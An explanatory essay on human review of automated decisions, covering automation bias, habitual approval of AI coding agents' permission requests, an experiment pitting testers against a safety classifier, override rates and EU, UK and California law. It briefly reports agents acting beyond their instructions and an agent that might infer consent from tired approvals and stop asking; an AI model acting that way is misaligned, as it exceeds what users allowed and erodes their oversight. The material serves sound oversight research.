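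Gains in output have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that among business customers that let a classifier approve the coding agent's actions, users complete about 25% more code changes. These users may have been more productive to begin with, and the figure doesn't measure whether the extra changes were good. Even so, a team that still approves each action by hand will feel pressure to keep up.

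The last pressure is that much of the harm from a mistake falls on outsiders. When software wrongly closes an account, the owner loses customers, contacts or years of photographs, while the platform loses a little advertising revenue. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase may partly reflect more people reporting to the group, and some of the takedowns may have been correct. But a company's financial accounts include reviewers' wages and leave out what users lose when a takedown is wrong.

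This can distort the decision. Suppose that a one-minute check costs a platform 30 cents and that one check in twenty prevents a wrongful removal. Preventing one wrongful removal then costs $6. If a wrongful removal costs the owner $20 and the platform 50 cents, the check is worth its cost overall, but the platform saves money by dropping it. If compensation or fines raised the platform's own cost above $6 per wrongful removal, keeping the reviewer would be cheaper for the platform, even with the same volume and software.

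## Effective review and review in name only

The 30-cent check was worth its cost because one check in twenty prevented a wrongful removal. If a tired reviewer prevents only a quarter as many, each one costs $24 to prevent, more than the $20.50 a wrongful removal costs the owner and the platform together. If the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes, the check still costs 30 cents and prevents nothing. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that including a human is unlikely, on its own, to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

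### What makes a review effective

Review is effective if the reviewer can notice a wrong decision, has time to notice it, and has the power to change it. Review is nominal if it is formally in place but would not stop a wrong decision. Both definitions concern what would happen if the machine made a mistake, so a reviewer who has approved a thousand correct decisions in a row may still be effective. Rejecting every tenth decision without reading it is not effective review, even though it stops about a tenth of the machine's mistakes.

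Some borderline cases show how the conditions interact, because a reviewer who sees less on the screen needs more time to notice a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, describes an agent that asks permission to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user can refuse and may have plenty of time, but nothing on the screen would reveal a harmful script. Opening the script might reveal the harm, if the user can read code and has a few minutes for each request.

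Review can also meet all three conditions and still be a poor use of time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people overseeing software that graded students' tests mostly began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks. They would have caught many mistakes, but the software saved them no work.

Reviewers can have more or less power to change a decision. Suppose a benefits officer who spots a wrongful refusal can only send a note to another department. The officer's review is close to effective if that department corrects nine in ten such refusals within a day, but it is review in name only if the department replies after the claimant has been evicted.

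A reviewer may also catch one kind of mistake but rarely notice another. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow the advice when the software discriminated as when it was designed to be fair. This may be because discrimination often shows up only across many decisions, so someone judging a single applicant can't see it.

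Lack of time is especially hard for managers to detect. Naito points out that if software makes V decisions with error rate p, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the organisation sees only the V × p × d errors they catch, not the V × p × (1 − d) they miss. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a day, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They correct 400 and miss 100. If volume doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they miss 600 but still correct 400, so a manager who counts corrections would see no change.

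Even reviewers with enough time and power can miss mistakes, in at least four ways. These failures often occur together, but different experiments reveal them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How an experiment can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer gives the machine's answer too much weight | Compare judgements made with and without the machine's answer |
| Vigilance decline | Attention falls as a session goes on | Compare the same task early and late in a session |
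| Low-prevalence effect | The reviewer misses more targets because they are rare | Show the same targets, but change how common they are |
| Habitual approval | The reviewer stops examining requests | Replace a routine request with an obviously bad one |

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) stress in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that its causes are technical, social and organisational as well as psychological, so telling reviewers to be careful addresses only part of the problem.

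*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

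| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the images in front of them, so they did not lack evidence. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated breast-imaging study with 20 trainee radiologists, more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but the sample is too small to establish the size of the benefit.

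Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors had a mean accuracy of 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter. If the planted errors did not affect the other three cases, accuracy on the cases with bad advice was about 62%, so the doctors were far from following the software blindly.

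Both experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of each gap reflects the missing benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that compares both kinds of advice with no advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what the professionals achieved alone.

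### Long sessions and rare mistakes

Vigilance decline is a fall in attention over time. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, usually by asking people to watch for brief signals that may come at any moment. In most review, by contrast, the item stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a radiologist whose attention lapses for ten seconds can look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening.

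People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it can arise without fatigue. The founding experiment was reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe and colleagues. Participants in a simulated baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. False alarms were negligible.

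Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe an explanation in which people give up each search sooner when targets are rare and also demand more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, the amount of evidence a person demands is called the criterion, and the ability to tell targets from everything else is called sensitivity, written d′. Most studies find that low prevalence changes the criterion and leaves sensitivity roughly the same.

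A hypothetical screener shows why a stricter criterion is tempting. Suppose that the screener's impression of how suspicious a bag looks follows a bell curve, with the same spread for harmless bags and for bags with weapons, and that the two averages lie three standard deviations apart, so d′ = 3. If p is the prevalence of weapons, the criterion that minimises the total number of mistakes, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless bag, is:

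criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

At a prevalence of 50%, the best criterion is 1.5, and the screener misses 7% of weapons. If prevalence falls to 1% and the screener keeps that criterion, they miss about 7 of the 100 weapons in 10,000 bags and wrongly stop 661 harmless bags. The best criterion is now 3.03, which reduces wrongful stops to 12 but raises missed weapons to 51. Total mistakes fall from 668 to 63. This change is sensible if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but disastrous if a missed weapon matters far more than a delayed passenger.

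The effect also occurs among professionals. In a breast-cancer screening study that WBUR (2011) reported, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers when they read them in one sitting, in a set of 100 cases of which half had cancer. Wolfe, who worked on the study, cautioned that 30% was not the clinic's normal miss rate, because the set included many difficult cases, but the comparison still holds because the cancers were the same in both settings.

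Rarity may also matter separately for each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Moderators who see plenty of violations could therefore still learn to overlook an unusual one.

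Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect comes from failing to see the target. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who rarely see a target start answering too quickly, and that many misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. This explanation fits keyboard experiments better than clinical work. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people mentally disengage when targets are rare, which would make the effect more like vigilance decline.

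*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, in which the effect appeared only when participants learned whether their answers were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broadened the category as clear examples became rarer. Content moderators who seldom learn whether they were right might therefore start flagging harmless posts when real violations become scarce, rather than missing more violations. This means the airport and cancer results may not apply to every review queue.

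### Habitual approval

A reviewer with automation bias considers the case but trusts the machine too much, whereas in habitual approval the reviewer has stopped considering the case, usually because earlier approvals caused no trouble. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, since they may ask for permission many times an hour.

Habitual approval is hard to blame on a few careless people, because careful people do it too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. The respondents were volunteers reporting on their own behaviour, and heavier users may both hear of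 more incidents and approve more requests.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour instead, analysing 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

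Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. The evidence is weaker than this argument suggests, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the agents received updates during the study. They did not measure code quality directly, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if the code improved.

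Software designers can make a similar mistake by treating each approval as a sign of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. An agent that learns from such approvals could wrongly infer that a tired user consents, and stop asking.

### The Claude Code experiment

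In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of whether people read permission requests. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had normally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. In the newer "auto mode", a classifier checks the commands and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what.

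The testers worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked.

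| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the two would have blocked 943 (89.6%). Adding the person would have raised the block rate by just over half a percentage point. People stopped only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so they were not making up for its weaknesses.

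People also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Vigilance decline and habitual approval could each explain the drop, and the experiment can't separate them. Some of the drop could also be a selection effect, because testers who click fastest may get through the most requests.

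The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the setting may have widened it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files or customers to lose. Developers protecting their own work might read more carefully. On the other hand, unlike ordinary users, the testers were being evaluated and knew it.

The choice of commands also matters. A clearly dangerous command suits a classifier because the danger is visible in the text, but many real mistakes depend on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asked an agent to tidy up some files knows whether that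 included deleting the backups. Testers on an assigned task had less of this knowledge, so the experiment could not fully measure people's most likely advantage over a classifier.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This one probably did not block everything, since the earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's everyday use.

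Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference supports the experiment's finding, but users chose their own mode, and those with riskier projects may have preferred to approve commands themselves.

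Above all, the experiment compares a classifier with people clicking through routine requests, not with well-designed review. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so the same people can be much more critical when review is arranged differently. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It conceded in its earlier post that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

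Few users seem to be that careful. A quarter of interactive sessions already start in a mode that skips permission requests, so in those sessions the classifier replaces no human review. The experiment is strong evidence that people mostly review routine permission requests in name only, but much weaker evidence about what they could catch if they saw fewer requests and understood the consequences of each.

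### When professionals catch the mistakes

A medical trial shows people working well with fallible software under better conditions. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one alone and the other with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system based on a language model. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of those by cardiologists working alone and 13.1% of those made with AMIE. Important content was missing from 37.4% and 17.8% respectively.

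The cardiologists reported that the software had probably hallucinated something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE concluded that two measurements of heart function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

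All three conditions for effective review were present. The cardiologists could compare AMIE's claims with the original scans and reports, they could question it, and they wrote the final assessment themselves. They also had time to do this, and they said AMIE saved time in about half of the cases.

The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from oversight, because it compared cardiologists with and without AMIE and had no group in which AMIE's assessments went unchecked. The cardiologists could also report only the hallucinations they noticed. The blind ratings are more convincing, since an error the cardiologists missed would have counted against the assisted group.

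The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the original images too, and wrong suggestions still misled them. But the researchers gave them ten correct suggestions before making 30% of the later ones wrong, and the radiologists couldn't ask the software to explain its suggestions. These differences might account for the contrasting results, but no experiment here isolates their effects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, so we know more about how people fail in such tasks than about how they oversee software at work.

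### How to read an override rate

Organisations often judge their reviewers by the override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that people change. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, an override rate of 3%. Careful reviewers would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless, so the low override rate does not prove that users are rubber-stamping. Anthropic says that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

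Three very different reviewers, each handling 1,000 requests, could produce the same figure:

| Reviewer | Bad requests received | Bad requests stopped | Good requests stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request correctly | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Notices only the most obvious problems | 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% |

With e for the machine's error rate, d for the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w for the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change, the relation is:

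override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × w

Every correction is an override, so the share of the software's mistakes that reviewers correct can be at most the override rate divided by the software's error rate. If an independent check shows that the software is wrong in 8% of cases and reviewers override 2% of all its decisions, they correct at most a quarter of its mistakes. If they override 12%, at least a third of their changes replace a correct decision with a wrong one. An override rate of 8% could come from perfect review or random clicking, so someone still has to check which decisions the reviewers changed.

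Catching rare dangers barely changes the override rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous request has an override rate only a tenth of a percentage point higher than if they caught none. The other rejections may be of safe but unwanted commands. The 97% figure therefore can't show whether Claude Code's users would stop a dangerous command. The experiment could test this because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

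A high override rate does not prove that review is good either. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode recommendations. In one study it reviews, some judges outperformed the algorithm. But in an experiment by Green and Chen, participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. In sentencing, age, employment, marital status and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and being Black was linked to longer sentences. Some overrides may therefore add bias rather than correct mistakes.

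Changes over time are equally ambiguous. Darapaneni and colleagues recount that judges in Kentucky first moved towards a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. The drift could mean that the judges had learned the tool's weaknesses or had returned to old habits. Similarly, rising approval of agents' code could mean that reviewers have learned when to trust the agents or that they are checking less carefully.

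Even an audit can't measure the machine's error rate where there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes automation bias hard to prove in law, because it may be impossible to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. A court can observe whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a detained defendant would have committed one if released.

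## What the law counts as human involvement

Proof of automation bias matters in law because several statutes make the legality of an automated decision, or the duties that come with it, depend on a person's role in it. None of the main statutes sets a maximum number of items per reviewer or a minimum time per item, so a court or regulator has to judge from other evidence whether a busy reviewer took part in a decision or merely confirmed it.

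### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Most of the million items in the earlier example would fall outside the article. Deleting a spam comment affects someone far less than refusing them a loan, though closing the account a shop trades through might have a comparable effect.

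An organisation may still automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These exceptions greatly reduce the work of human review. If a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications a day and 2% of the applicants ask for a human, staff have 200 cases to review, which takes six reviewers at ten minutes per case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that the contract exception would apply even where a person could have made the decision.

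If "solely" is read literally, an organisation can avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". Regulators have tried to prevent this. In 2018 guidance, the EU data protection authorities said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The UK regulator warned in 2020 that a decision can still fall under Article 22 after a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

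In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) extended the article to some decisions that a human formally makes. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, the agency disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated it.

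Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case, which said that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". That finding has the same weakness as an override rate, because the banks might have refused the same people without seeing the score. The CJEU didn't have to settle this, because the German court had framed its question on the assumption that the bank relied strongly on the score.

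SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, but Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling more broadly. They think a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to change it, provided the machine's output was decisive. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, similarly advises that, in practice, organisations should presume a system is deciding on its own where staff rely heavily on its recommendations, though the paper disclaims any legal interpretation.

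### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK and California

The UK has since written the regulators' word "meaningful" into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" beyond requiring anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics).

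It also relaxed the old restriction, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A nominal reviewer is therefore less likely to satisfy British law than a literal reading of the GDPR, but an organisation that fails the test has more freedom to automate the decision.

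California's privacy regulations are more specific. They apply to businesses that use software for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and businesses already doing so have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Having enough time is not a separate condition, but a reviewer who has no time to analyse the other information can't meet the second one. A business whose reviewers don't meet the conditions may still automate decisions, but it must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

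### A person for complaints

The Digital Services Act requires human involvement later, when a user complains. A platform's software may remove a post alone, but Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints made through its internal system under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024.

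"Supervision" could mean that a qualified person considers each complaint, or that such a person oversees software that settles most of them. The ban on deciding solely by automated means supports the first, stricter reading, but it doesn't specify how closely the person must examine each complaint.

High volume is a weak reason not to have people review appeals. TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, and reviewing them again at one minute each would take about 190 reviewers a day. Including unsuccessful appeals and spending longer on difficult ones would require more reviewers, but probably still far fewer than the 37,000 estimated earlier for checking every flag.

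### The AI Act and the causes of automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations prepare for oversight. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, education, asylum and access to public services, but does not mention content moderation.

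The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the Act does not give human autonomy as a purpose, although legal scholars often do. This matters for nominal review because a reviewer who catches nothing doesn't reduce risk, even if their presence arguably respects autonomy.

These duties do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed in July, delayed the duties, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.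 By October the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent and trained. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has mainly gained time.

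Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but they think it is awkward to place the duty on providers. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and whether staff have to answer for their decisions, all of which affect automation bias. A provider could add a warning to the screen and claim to have complied, even as the deployer doubles the number of cases each reviewer handles.

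Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that has no effect should not be enough. They also argue that the competence and support required by Article 26 should include protection against automation bias. Both readings are plausible, but no court has confirmed them. A reviewer's awareness of the bias is also hard to prove, because a single mistaken approval could have many causes. An expert might instead examine the time stamps of many decisions for signs of inattention.

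Providers could also overreact. If a system constantly warns that its output may be wrong, reviewers may reject correct recommendations, which harms the deployer and the people concerned. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that they cover distrust of accurate software as well as other biases. They preferred this to changing the Act, which they thought unlikely to happen soon. The Act has since changed, but most of the standards are unfinished and could still include such a reference.

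There is another gap because some systems escape the high-risk rules altogether. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and is not meant to replace that assessment without proper human review. A person may still defer to such a system, but the duty to warn about automation bias does not apply to it.

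### A clerk with 400 recommendations

Suppose a clerk at a lender reviews 400 software recommendations a day, 300 to approve a loan and 100 to refuse one. The clerk has six hours to review them, or 54 seconds each. The screen shows a score, a recommendation and a one-line reason. The full file takes five minutes to read. The clerk is allowed to overrule the software, but nobody has explained what the score means. On a typical day the clerk changes four recommended approvals to refusals and follows all 100 recommended refusals.

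The table applies each test as if the lender were subject to it.

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Pass | A person confirms every decision |
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Fail | The clerk cannot weigh the file in the time available |
| SCHUFA ruling | Fail | A recommended refusal always leads to a refusal |
| UK "meaningful involvement" | Fail | The clerk adds almost nothing to the software's assessment |
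| California's regulations | Fail | The clerk has authority, but cannot interpret the score and does not analyse the file |
| AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | Unclear | A warning on the screen may or may not be enough |
| AI Act, Article 26 (lender) | Fail | The clerk lacks training and support |
| Digital Services Act, if the items were users' complaints | Unclear | A person decides, but may not be qualified and barely looks |

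The clerk's four changes do not help the lender under the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned what happened after a low score. If the lender reported only the overall agreement rate of 99%, it would hide that no applicant benefited from the review. The clerk may also have no real power to change a result. The EDPS describes software that sorted Polish jobseekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally change the result, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

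Even a diligent clerk would not have enough time. Reading all 400 files would take 33 hours, and reading only the 100 recommended refusals would take more than eight. The lender could instead let the software approve loans alone and have two clerks review the recommended refusals, with about seven minutes for each. The automatic approvals would need to fall under one of the GDPR's exceptions, probably the one for contracts, and the lender would have to train the clerks. If the clerks still agreed with every refusal after reading the files, the lender would need other evidence that the score was not decisive, such as judgements the clerks had recorded before seeing it.

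The time a review needs depends on the task, so the number 400 alone is not enough to settle the matter. The EDPS observes that checking whether a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. If the clerk only had to confirm that the name on an application matched the name on an identity card, 54 seconds would be ample.

### Whether passing the tests would help

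Green doubts that reviewers would protect people even if they passed such tests. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and found that 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches, because people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

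Some of that evidence concerns remedies that legislators favour. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Police in London who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions overruled risk scores, but often to detain defendants the tool recommended releasing. A regulator that treats frequent overrides as proof of meaningful review could therefore reward bad decisions, and would also give the clerk a reason to reverse a few recommendations at random.

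Green also claims that ineffective oversight does harm because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no use if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

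Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who sell or run a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. But the investigators had not chosen to buy the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

The first claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee software well. The AMIE trial is one counterexample. Green cites another evaluation, in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Green accepts that better design could help, for instance by asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see the machine's. Design duties like those in the AI Act may therefore be useful, provided that somebody checks whether the design works.

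Green also argues that even perfect oversight would legitimise systems that are unjust however accurate they are, such as some police surveillance. But effective oversight is a good reason to permit a system whose only fault was its errors. If a system's purpose is unjust, the case against it rests on that injustice and depends little on how good the reviewers are.

A more direct response to the first claim is to test the overseers. Green proposes that agencies test how laypeople and then practitioners work with an algorithm before adopting it, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that such a test is possible at large scale.

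Under Green's wider proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, publish its evidence and win approval from the public or an elected body. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can already use surveillance technology only after the council has debated and approved it. The EDPS describes a related scheme by Laux, called institutionalised distrust, which assumes that overseers may be mistaken or biased. It includes limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, published test results and the right to challenge the outcome in court. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the AI Act for lacking provisions on oversight by organisations, as opposed to individuals.

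Institutional checks handle high volume better than individual review does, because the work they require depends mainly on how many systems an organisation uses and how often it changes them. A lender can test one scoring system thoroughly whether it handles 400 applications a day or 400,000. But a test of the whole system cannot show whether the software has confused a particular applicant with somebody else. Reviewing a sample has the same limit, and the EDPS warns that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer unnoticed errors. They still need the right to have a person look at their own case.

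## What is lost when nobody reviews the decisions

Reading one person's case does some things that testing the system as a whole can't. A reviewer may catch errors that depend on context the software lacks, and tends to make different mistakes from the software. Reviewers also produce fresh judgements to compare with the software's, notice when a rule no longer works, can explain a decision and answer for it, and stay in practice at deciding. An organisation loses all of this if it removes review entirely, but it can keep most of it without having a person review every item.

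| What the reviewer contributes | Where it takes a person |
|---|---|
| Catching errors that depend on missing context | On items where context is likely to matter |
| Making different mistakes from the software | On a few items at all times |
| Fresh judgements to measure against | On a random sample, including items the software passed |
| Noticing where a rule fails | On a range of items, if staff can get the rule changed |
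| Explaining and answering for a decision | On appeal for minor decisions, beforehand for severe ones |
| The skill to take over | On enough items to keep staff in practice |

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that staff had to review accusations of fraud under the 30-year-old system that MiDAS replaced. One aim of the new system was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

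The agency's own consultant, CSG, had proposed a less automated process in which the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* (2020). An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so even this design made it easier to follow the software than to overrule it. The agency instead wanted to automate as much of the process as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

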